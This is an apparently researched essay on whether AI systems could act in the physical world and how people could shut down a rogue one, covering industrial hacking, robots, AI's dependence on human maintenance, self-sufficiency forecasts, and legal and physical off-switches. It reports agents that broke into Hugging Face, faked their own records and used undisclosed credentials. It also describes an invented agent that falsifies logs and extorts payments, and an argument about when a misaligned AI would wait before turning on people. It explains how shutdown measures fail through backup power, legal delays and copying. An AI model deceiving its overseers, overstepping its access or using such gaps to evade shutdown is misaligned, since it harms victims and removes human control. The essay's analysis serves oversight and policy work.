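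A simulated plant leaves out many features of a real one, such as relief valves, undocumented old wiring, and operators who notice when a pump sounds wrong. But tests can also use physical equipment. For this year's Locked Shields, a NATO exercise in Estonia, trainers built a working power-generation system with real controllers, and Computer Weekly reports that 16 teams had to defend it against live attack. A similar trial with AI attackers would reveal far more than another simulation.

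The May result is probably out of date because models are improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of hacking task that models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend. Current models can probably reach some undefended industrial controls without help, but how much physical damage they could then do is unknown.

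### Laboratories run by a model

Breaking machines is only part of what a program might do with them. It can also use them to find things out.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 ran part of a laboratory. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply by using the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose how much of each ingredient to mix, and an ordinary program rejected any recipe the equipment could not handle. Robots mixed the remaining recipes in small wells on plastic plates, kept them warm and measured how much protein each produced. GPT-5 used the results to choose the next round of recipes.

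Six rounds covered more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The protein's cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698. This improves on work by specialists, although it concerns only one well-studied protein. People still had to prepare the chemicals and load the machines.

In 2023 a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that the robots in its automated laboratory had run for 17 days and made 41 of 58 new materials proposed by computer. Other chemists checked the measurements and argued that none of the 41 was new. The robots had mixed and heated the powders competently, but the software had misidentified the resulting materials.

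A model can run a narrow series of experiments from start to finish when robots can do each step and an instrument can score the result. Most laboratory work does not yet meet these conditions, because samples get stuck or reagents spoil and a person has to notice.

### Cars, drones and robots

Driverless cars are the best-established case. By the end of 2025 the American company Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to study the safety of AI in machines, explain that cars are ahead of other robots because a safe car mainly has to avoid touching things, while most useful physical work requires touching them.

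Software can fly drones. In 2023 a drone flown by a program from the University of Zurich won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In the war in Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack on their own after jamming cuts the radio link, although a person normally picks the target.

Robots that handle objects are further behind. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, ranks robots on six levels of independence. At level 3, a robot follows spoken or written instructions through several steps but needs a person to step in when it asks. At level 4, it completes long jobs and recovers from routine failures with nobody on site. The survey found no evidence of a robot working at level 4 for a sustained period across a broad range of tasks. Alt and colleagues report that models trained on large collections of robot data still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks,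 with the exception of a model called π0.5, which can work in kitchens and bedrooms it has never encountered.

The programs that steer cars and drones are specialised, and most of them could not hold a conversation. A general model like Claude has no body, but it can move a machine by telling it where to go, without having to steer. In December 2025 NASA used Claude to plan two drives for Perseverance, its one-tonne rover on Mars. The model used pictures of the ground to produce a list of points for the rover to pass through. Engineers checked the plan, and the rover drove about 450 metres.

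General models do worse when they have to deal with a room full of people. In 2025 Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shop and café, had several of them control a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to pass the butter. The best model completed 40% of the steps, compared with 95% for people steering the same robot. The models are now more than a year old, so the gap has probably narrowed.

For now, an AI that took over robots would gain vehicles, cameras and some factory arms, but few machines that could repair a pipe or look after a data centre. Alt and colleagues argue that robots may be harder to shut down than chatbots, since somebody may have to visit every warehouse, hospital and home that has one.

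### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, made the best general case for doubting how much a machine could achieve by intelligence alone. In an essay of 2008 he gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that a sufficiently clever mind could solve problems such as disease just by thinking about them. His target was the prediction that superhuman AI would transform the world almost overnight. The reasoning goes like this:

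1. New knowledge about the world needs evidence as well as thought.
2. Much of that evidence comes from experiments, and cells, chemicals and patients react at their own speed.
3. Using the knowledge usually means building something, which is also slow.
4. A much faster mind would therefore still have to wait.

Simulation is the obvious way to avoid step 2. Kelly accepts that it can save time, but every simulation leaves something out, and only a real experiment will show whether the omission mattered.

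Some arithmetic helps to judge how strong this is. For a project that goes back and forth between thinking and testing:

total time = rounds × (thinking time per round + physical time per round)

In a hypothetical example, a programmer and a biologist each need 20 rounds of thinking and testing, with three days of thinking per round. The programmer's test takes an hour, and the biologist has to wait a week for cells to grow. In the first variation, an AI does the thinking a hundred times faster. In the second, it also needs only five rounds.

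| | Programming | Cell biology |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, 20 rounds | 61 days | 200 days |
| Thinking 100 times faster, 20 rounds | 1.4 days | 141 days |
| Thinking 100 times faster, 5 rounds | 9 hours | 35 days |

The second row illustrates Kelly's point. Faster thinking makes the programming project more than 40 times quicker but the biology project only 1.4 times quicker. Even a mind that thought instantly would need 140 days for the 20 rounds of cell growth.

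Kelly claims too much in the third row. Intelligence can't speed up the cells, but it can reduce the number of times anyone has to wait for them, by choosing more informative experiments or running many at once. GPT-5's experiment with Ginkgo tested about 6,000 recipes in an average round, though three of the rounds took about two months, which supports Kelly's main point. Running more tests at once also can't shorten some waits. If a drug's effects take five years to appear, a trial will need five years to show them, however many patients it has.

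Premise 2 depends a lot on whether a plan requires new equipment or can use what already exists. An AI that needed its own factories or a new technology would have to go through years of construction and failed tests, mostly in view of other people, and Kelly's argument gives good reason to expect that people would have time to react. It gives much less reason to expect this when the equipment already exists. Breaking into a network is nearly all thinking, which is why a run on Zero Energy could take five hours, and an intruder who gets in can open a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second.

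Even sabotage may require experiments if it has to be precise. The makers of Stuxnet reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first. Cruder damage requires less testing. The attackers in Ukraine spent at least six months preparing, then opened the breakers in minutes. Crews had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand to restore power.

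## What a running AI system needs from the physical world

Repair crews like those in Ukraine also keep AI running. Premise 3, that an AI system runs on machines people own and maintain, is true today. Some sceptics infer that an AI that attacked the people who maintain its hardware would soon stop working, so a clever one would leave them alone. How reassuring this is depends on how quickly a system would fail without people and how long it will go on needing them.

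### From seconds to decades

An AI system in a data centre depends on at least six things. It would stop at once if the electricity failed, but it could run for years after the last chip factory closed.

1. Electricity. Most operators keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). The generators can take ten seconds to start, as the trade magazine Mission Critical notes, so batteries fill the gap. An industry standard described in Mission Critical requires fuel on site for at least 12 hours, after which somebody has to deliver more.
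2. Cooling. Densely packed AI racks reach critical temperatures within seconds if a pump fails and no spare takes over, writes McGlocklin (2026), in *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers*, an engineer at a company that sells cooling equipment. Ordinary data centres can tolerate a cooling failure for minutes, according to Uptime Institute (2023).
3. Network. A training step, which needs every chip, takes about 20 seconds in the Meta runs described by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, so a broken link inside the data centre can stall the whole run in less than a minute. Losing the outside connection doesn't stop a model, but it immediately cuts the model off from its users and tools.
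4. Technicians and spare parts. IBM reported that 2 to 5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month and that many of the faults needed a repair by the manufacturer, as *ReviveMoE* (2026) recounts. Without technicians, a cluster would shrink noticeably within months.
5. Replacement chips. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the life of an AI chip at about five to seven years.
6. The industries behind the chips. Closing them would stop nothing until the existing chips wore out, but restarting them could take decades. That is Timothy B. Lee's guess for a case in which everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, in a conversation between Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*.

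A cooling failure leaves so little time to respond because AI racks produce a lot of heat in a small space. One Californian operator interviewed by DCD, another trade magazine, handles up to 250 kilowatts per rack, enough to warm 50 litres of water by more than one degree a second. Even when the cooling works, hot weather can affect performance. Midday heat made the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run vary by 1 to 2% over the day, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

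A system that loses power or cooling can usually be restarted when the supply returns, because its weights stay on disk. The exception is when heat has damaged the machines. Losing the technicians would do less harm on the first day, but nobody would be left to undo the harm.

### How long the chips would last

Meta's Llama 3 training figures allow an estimate of how fast an abandoned data centre would decay. Over 54 days, a training run on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, about once every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72.

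yearly failure rate = (220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

If chips keep failing at that rate and nobody replaces them, the time until half are gone is:

ln 2 ÷ 0.091 ≈ 7.6 years

The percentages that Meta printed beside its counts imply 126 faulty chips, not 148, which would lower the yearly rate to about 8%.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that each fault permanently disables one chip, and that power and cooling continue. The first assumption is too optimistic because old hardware wears out, and the second is too pessimistic because restarting fixes some failures. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a smaller study, on 256 chips, in which it fixed 73%.

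In newer figures from Meta, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a run with about 32,000 chips. Chip and memory faults caused 30% of them. With eight chips to a server, these faults amount to about 3% of chips a year, a rate Meta's engineers attribute partly to removing malfunctioning chips early. But they also report that a run on 100,000 chips fails every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as the smaller run would suggest. If the mix of faults is the same, the yearly rate is back to 9%.

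| Hardware | Failure rate | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 chips | 9% a year | 7.6 years |
| Meta, about 32,000 chips | 3% a year | 22 years |
| Meta, 100,000 chips | 9% a year | 8 years |
| IBM clusters, all hardware | 2 to 5% a month | 14 to 34 months |

The 22-year figure is too high, since the chips would wear out long before then. The IBM figure covers more kinds of equipment than the chips, and some of that hardware would presumably have worked again after a restart. An unattended cluster would probably lose half its capacity in one to eight years.

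A model in service can keep running despite much of this decay. If a copy needs eight linked chips and stops when any of them fails, half of all copies would stop within a year at the 9% rate. Software could then regroup the chips that still worked. Meta's software already does something similar, and the 54 days of the Llama 3 run required significant human intervention only three times. But the software works around broken machines and does not repair them. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes running about 2,000 AI chips for several months, reports that repair time depended mostly on when the outside servicing firm could come.

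### Cracked turbines

The power equipment may fail well before the chips do. When thousands of chips start or pause together, a data centre's demand for electricity rises or falls sharply. Meta's Llama 3 team noticed swings of tens of megawatts, and the largest sites have since grown to around a gigawatt, roughly the demand of Boston.

*AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) describes the effects of these power swings, drawing on what more than three dozen power experts told Bloomberg. Cranks have broken off small gas engines. Turbines have cracked at sites in the UK and, according to one unnamed source, at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Batteries that operators installed to smooth out the swings have sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks. A person who finances data centres said some run only about 80% of the time, which means they are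 offline for about 73 days a year. Microsoft is asking for 99.999% uptime at a planned site in Texas, which would allow about five minutes offline a year.

Several of these sources are anonymous and some sell equipment that would solve the problem, so the scale of the damage is uncertain. The strain is also worst during training. An AI that was only keeping existing copies running could draw power more evenly, and operators already do this by giving idle chips pointless calculations. Still, a battery that lasts a few weeks is a much tighter limit than a chip that lasts several years. For now, an AI data centre needs people above all for its engines, pumps and batteries, and the power stations and fuel deliveries it depends on need people too.

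### Would an AI destroy its own caretakers?

AI Impacts gives the fullest version of the argument that this dependence protects people. It is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of an AI so powerful that everyone on Earth falls over dead in the same second:

1. An AI that wants to get rid of humanity presumably has long-term goals that people obstruct.
2. It can pursue those goals only while it keeps running.
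3. It keeps running only because people operate the grid, make the chips and repair the machines.
4. Killing everyone would therefore defeat the AI's own purpose.

One objection is that a very intelligent system could work out how to do these jobs itself. AI Impacts replies that it couldn't be sure until it had tried, and that people are much more likely to notice an AI practising chip-making than an AI lying about its intentions. It could perhaps force or persuade experts to help, but it would need all the relevant ones, and they are spread across many countries. AI Impacts accepts that the argument fails if an AI doesn't care whether it survives, but points out that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power.

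The argument works best against the scenario it was written for, a sudden massacre by an AI that plans far ahead. It gives such a system a reason to wait, and the strength of that reason depends on a comparison. Let p be the chance that the AI achieves its goals if it turns on people now, and q the chance if it cooperates for the time being. Waiting makes sense as long as:

p < q

An AI's dependence on people keeps p low, but q may also be low. A model whose owner is about to retrain it with different goals or replace it with a newer model has little to gain from cooperation, so its need for technicians will restrain it less.

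### RAND's extinction study

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study that identified a similar requirement by asking whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

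They examined three threats:

- Nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they judged that it would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads.
- A pandemic was a plausible route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, though, and a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. The AI would have to reach every community that had isolated itself.
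- Ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. Secret industrial production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. It would need the last because society would collapse before everyone was dead, and someone or something would still have to kill the survivors. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody will eventually build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. So the team did not confirm its hypothesis. It found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but it could not rule out two routes.

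A group that works on existential risk published a rebuttal the following month. It objected that RAND had tried to guess the methods of something far cleverer than its researchers and had no good reason to stop at three threats. Its main complaint was that the study asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI that gained control of humanity this way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted.

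The distinction between control and extinction is right, and it matters for premise 3 because a ruler can need its subjects. The Dutch example is less convincing. The German army had invaded four days before the raid and already overrun much of the country, so the Dutch surrendered to bombers and an army, the kind of physical power that sceptics say an AI would lack. RAND can also fairly answer that it set out to study only extinction. Its four requirements for that outcome are hard to meet, but they do not apply to a disaster that kills a million people.

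### When AI could do without people

Dependence on human labour restrains an AI only until AI systems become self-sufficient, meaning that they can keep their own hardware running and replace it without people. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting framework Karnofsky used for his count of AI copies, proposed in January 2026 that forecasters should treat self-sufficiency as a milestone. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes a population of AIs that could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. These AIs would have to run the power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips, and build and repair the robots that did this work.

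Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and will more likely than not happen within ten. In a conversation with Cotra, Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee accepts the figure.

One point of disagreement is whether robots are limited by their software or their hardware. Tens of thousands of humanoid robots may already exist, and Cotra suspects that they are of little use mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI would make the existing machines useful fairly soon. Lee thinks the hardware is a problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can lift a fragile object without crushing it, and the rest of the body works for decades and heals after a cut. A robot whose elbow motor wears out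 after a week could not replace a miner. Lee also remembers visiting a company whose delivery robots worked well on the pavements of a university campus. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Chip factories in Taiwan rely on thousands of people who know, for example, which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra answers that companies will pay to train AIs on these jobs, because chip production is holding the AI industry back, and that a sufficiently general system could learn the rest by trial and error. This is plausible for chip factories, where the profits are large, but less so for every mine, cable duct and valve supplier that the factories indirectly rely on. Cotra accepts that those would need general-purpose robots.

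Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated from the growth of comparable products that robots of a mature design could double in number every 10 to 16 months, but it was unsure whether this was optimistic or pessimistic. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The main shortage is of precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately. Current supplies limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output.

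Forecasts for humanoid robots differ widely even for the current year. Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, as Fortune (2026) reports. The market research firm Berg Insight expects 16,000 in 2026 and 26 million in 2040, according to I-Connect007. Bank of America's 2026 figure is more than five times Berg Insight's, but the growth rates are similar, with shipments doubling about every 13 months in Bank of America's forecast and every 16 in Berg Insight's.

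These rates give a rough date for a robot workforce as large as the human one that Cotra has in mind:

years needed = doubling time × log₂(target output ÷ current output)

Going from 17,000 a year to ten million a year takes about 9.2 doublings, or 8 to 12 years at 10 to 16 months each, if suppliers make enough reducers and demand never slackens. Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore requires a possible rate of growth in the number of machines, but it also requires most of them to be about as useful as a person, and there is much less evidence for that. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, easily repaired robots will take another 10 to 20 years, and no such prototype exists yet.

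Lee would expect an earlier date if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids rose rapidly, even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would expect a later one if robots failed to take over more of the work of making chips and power. She also mentions a route without humanoids, in which very advanced AIs use human helpers and laboratories to develop tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Nobody can predict how fast this route would develop, and Kelly's point about slow experiments applies fully to it.

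### Needing people without obeying them

An AI could depend on people without being controlled by them. Medieval kings depended on peasants for food, yet the peasants seldom had much say in how a king ruled. They could have starved him by refusing to work, but only by acting together, and soldiers could punish the first village that tried. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra similarly considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical jobs.

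Maintenance staff might not even know there was anything to refuse. A technician who replaces a faulty memory module doesn't know what the machine was calculating and has no reason to ask. OpenAI's security staff were in much the same position when they repaired the server that the company's agents had overloaded.

As long as AI needs tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries, coercing them all would be very difficult, and any large group could bring the system down by staying at home. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots can replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra worries about a time when a few thousand workers would be enough, because an AI might find that many willing helpers, or threaten them. Lee thinks AI will keep needing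 far more people than that, since someone has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine there jams. This disagreement probably deserves more attention than the date of full self-sufficiency, because the protection that comes from needing so many people could disappear well before AI can do without human workers.

A system can cause harm without planning to survive. The Morris worm, for example, overloaded the computers it was running on. An AI agent that blacked out a region while pursuing a narrow task might cut off its own power, but the blackout would still harm the people there. The dependence argument applies to a system that plans years ahead and aims to keep running. Dependence gives little protection against a system that is careless, is following a short-term goal, or has instructions from someone to do damage.

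People also depend on AI systems. Malik reports estimates that an AI data centre loses between thousands and hundreds of thousands of dollars in revenue for each minute it is stopped, and its customers lose whatever they were using the AI for. At present, most customers could go back to older methods with some inconvenience, and nearly all human work could continue without AI, whereas a data centre might fail within days or weeks without human help. People therefore have the stronger position, but that changes as organisations hand over jobs to AI and let the old skills lapse. A haulage firm that has dismissed its dispatchers can't stop using the software that replaced them until it has hired new ones and taught them the routes. If AI systems came to manage food deliveries, hospital rotas and the grid, refusing to maintain them would hurt people within hours.

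## Switching off a system whose location is known

A strike by maintenance workers could take weeks to stop a data centre. Premise 4, that people can stop a dangerous system in time, needs something faster. Its easiest case is a system that runs in one known building and has no copy anywhere else. Even there, people succeed only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the decision < time until serious harm

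Unplugging a system may take seconds, but noticing a problem and deciding to act can take much longer. OpenAI began stopping the agents that broke into Hugging Face only 11 days after launching them, because for most of that time it did not realise how much was wrong.

### Six measures

An AI system has several off-switches, and different people hold them. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, arrange the American ones as a ladder that ends with the bluntest:

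| Measure | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the system | The developer, or the firm that uses the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Taking it off the network and revoking its credentials | The developer or the cloud provider | It holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| Stopping the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
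| Closing the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its own systems; a court order takes time |
| Forcing network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchange points and the owner of the building | There are many companies to reach, one missed route is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cutting grid power | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

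The measures differ in what keeps running afterwards. If the florist's website revokes the agent's credential, the password or digital key that gives it access, the model keeps running but can't order any more flowers. Stopping the model frees the chips but leaves the weights on disk, so somebody can start it again. Closing the facility also stops every other system in the building. None of the six measures undoes a step the agent has already taken, such as ordering flowers or installing a program on someone else's computer.

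Six safeguards sound like plenty. If each failed one time in five, independently of the others, all six would fail together about once in 16,000 emergencies:

0.2⁶ ≈ 0.00006

Colgan and colleagues explain why this is the wrong calculation. The earlier measures fail if the developer won't or can't act, if the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or if people take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about all of these by deceiving or threatening the right people. If it falsifies its logs, for example, the monitoring fails and nobody orders the other five measures, so all six fail about one time in five.

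There is some evidence for the first two kinds of failure. According to the white paper, agents in tests have shown signs that they can get round monitoring, and agents have already obtained and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

### A rogue agent in a leased data centre

Colgan and colleagues are most interested in mid-sized emergencies, because in a very large one officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Their example is a moderately dangerous agent running on identifiable hardware.

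A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model from its developer to run privately, and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building that houses equipment for many tenants. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its machines, so the developer can't stop the model.

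Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. Throughout, it gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

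The example is invented, but most of its parts are familiar. Companies license models for private use and rent space in shared buildings, and OpenAI's agents faked entries in their own records in July. It is less certain that one agent could keep this up for weeks across hundreds of organisations without any victim tracing the intrusion to the firm.

Once somebody traces the system, the firm could switch off its own machines, but it would find no reason in its records to believe the accusation. The next person to ask is the building's operator, who could disconnect the firm's racks in minutes if willing. A cautious operator would probably ask for a court order, because the contract promises the firm uninterrupted power, the evidence comes from strangers, and a mistake could end in a lawsuit.

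Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail today, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The machines can be hard to find even when the building is known, because an internet address typically leads to a provider, and only the provider's records connect the address to a particular rack.

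### Where to cut the power

Electricity reaches a server through a chain of equipment:

grid → transfer switch → batteries → server

The generators join the chain at the transfer switch. A utility can cut the supply only at the left-hand end, and the data centre's owner has bought everything further right so that such a cut has no effect. According to Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by an engineer who designs power systems for data centres, a switch operates within a fraction of one cycle of the current, and the building "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

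The biggest demonstration so far was an accident. At 7:56 on the morning of 22 July 2026, a transmission line failed in Ashburn, Virginia, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Protective equipment isolated the fault within about a twentieth of a second, as designed, but the data centres' own controls detected the disturbance and moved the buildings to backup power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the total load they took off the grid at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of demand on the network that PJM Interconnection runs across 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM says this was the largest event of its kind it had experienced. When the first group of data centres disconnected, the voltage rose, which caused a second group to disconnect about a minute later. All of them were back on the grid within half an hour.

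Nobody had ordered these sites to disconnect, and half an hour is a short test, but other events lasted longer. On 10 July 2024, a fault in the same region caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand to leave the grid, and most of it did not return for hours. According to Power Magazine, the buildings' controls counted three voltage dips within a minute and switched the buildings to backup power, where they stayed until someone reconnected them by hand. In the summer of 2025, a fire at a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's newsletter article *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites the state's environmental agency.

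So a grid cut alone would not stop a typical data centre for at least some hours. How many depends mainly on diesel. A large generator burns roughly 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so for a site that draws 100 megawatts:

100,000 kW × 0.27 ≈ 27,000 litres per hour

That is nearly a full road tanker every hour. If the site stores enough for 12 hours, the police can shut it down by turning back the tankers, but it will keep running until that supply is gone. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to break into the hardest practice network, so an agent that kept its internet connection during those 12 hours might have time for most of another intrusion.

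Sites with their own gas-fired power plants are harder to shut down, since a pipeline doesn't run out after 12 hours. Somebody would also have to close the gas valve, which probably belongs to a different company from the power line. Some AI data centres, however, have less backup than an ordinary one. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its new site in Atlanta has no generators or battery systems for its AI chips, because the local grid is reliable enough. Cutting grid power there would stop the model at once.

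Cutting the power inside the building, between the batteries and the servers, is much more effective. Staff can open the circuit breakers for a row of racks. Many computer rooms also have an emergency button, meant for fires, that disconnects both the equipment and the cooling. The physical part of premise 4 therefore holds for a known site if someone with access to the building is willing to act.

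### What American officials can order today

If nobody inside is willing to switch the system off, officials have to compel them. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the grid's rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency. The rules' drafters did not imagine a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away.

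In 2026 the US government used emergency powers over data centres' electricity to prevent blackouts during hot weather. *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes an order of 18 May in which the Energy Secretary authorised the grid operator PJM to make data centres and other large customers run their backup generators as a last resort. By July the Energy Department had given PJM this kind of authorisation six times and had issued another for a grid that runs from Montana to Louisiana, Spotlight PA (2026) reports. Under such an order, a data centre switches from the grid to its own generators and all its computers keep running.

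The US Communications Act of 1934, as Congress amended it during the Second World War, also allows a president who proclaims a war or a threat of war to close any facility for communication by wire. An extortion scheme run by a commercial agent probably would not qualify. Even if it did, officials would still have to find every cable and wireless link into the building.

Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. In an encouraging precedent, Microsoft and US marshals used a court order in March 2011 to seize servers from hosting companies in several American cities. The servers controlled Rustock, a network of about a million infected computers that sent billions of spam messages a day. The spam stopped almost immediately after the seizure.

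But investigators had spent months preparing the Rustock case, and Rustock could not read the news or change its plans. A judge asked to close a data centre would want to know who had identified the machines, how sure they were, and what would happen to the other tenants. Heatmap News warns that an agent might use the delay to copy itself elsewhere. Even without copying itself, an agent with access to a hospital's systems could do serious harm within an afternoon.

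### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill's two main provisions. Developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order the slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. According to the German broadcaster DW, a company would disable or throttle a number of technical processes. The bill does not call for a physical switch. It was still in committee in mid-September.

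It would probably help most by shortening the time needed to decide. One named official could give the order, and companies could not say they had no way to obey it. For a model that runs on its developer's own machines, that is most of what an emergency would require.

It would do much less in the leased data centre, where the developer has no control over the agent and an order to the developer would achieve nothing. Colgan and colleagues argue more broadly that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism is slightly unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which does require a working mechanism, but a developer's mechanism can't cut the power in someone else's building.

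The power to order a shutdown would not have made much difference at Hugging Face either. OpenAI controlled the machines and could have stopped the agents at any time, but it didn't know it needed to. Congressman Ted Lieu also argues for deadlines, including seven days to report an incident to the responsible department and 48 hours for the department to tell Congress about the most serious ones. The attack on Hugging Face was over in less than a week, so a report on the seventh day would have helped investigators but come too late to stop the attack.

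### California, Europe and Britain

California came close to requiring an off-switch two years earlier. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers, before training such a model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it and any versions under their control. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using. This second requirement would have applied to the leased data centre if it was large enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

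SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require an off-switch or let the state order a shutdown.

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps run an electricity network or screens job applicants, to design them so that a supervisor can halt them in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone it to late 2027. Under separate rules, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also ask a company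 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. A withdrawal removes the model from the European market but does not shut down data centres elsewhere, such as in Virginia.

Britain has no dedicated AI statute, and in September 2026 its government refused to commit to a legal off-switch. In an emergency, ministers would probably have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations. The regulations could be drastic, but officials would have to draft them during the emergency.

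### Deciding to use it

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, thinks local measures could be enough for incidents like those seen so far. "You literally unplug a cable," he says in Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* He calls a worldwide shutdown almost impossible, but a local cut-off "probably technically trivial". He doubts that companies would want to shut down a system, because doing so costs them money and helps their competitors.

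A simple model shows how a reasonable company could wait too long. A shutdown is worthwhile if:

chance that the danger is real × harm prevented > cost of the shutdown

Suppose a day offline costs a company $20 million and its customers another $30 million, and the system will do $10 billion of damage if it is out of control. Counting everyone's losses, somebody should switch it off once the chance that it is out of control passes 0.5%. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage and ignores its customers' losses, it will wait until the chance reaches 2%. These figures are invented, and the gap would shrink if courts made the company pay for more of the harm. The gap matters most in the early hours of an incident, when the evidence is weak and the chance may well lie between the two thresholds.

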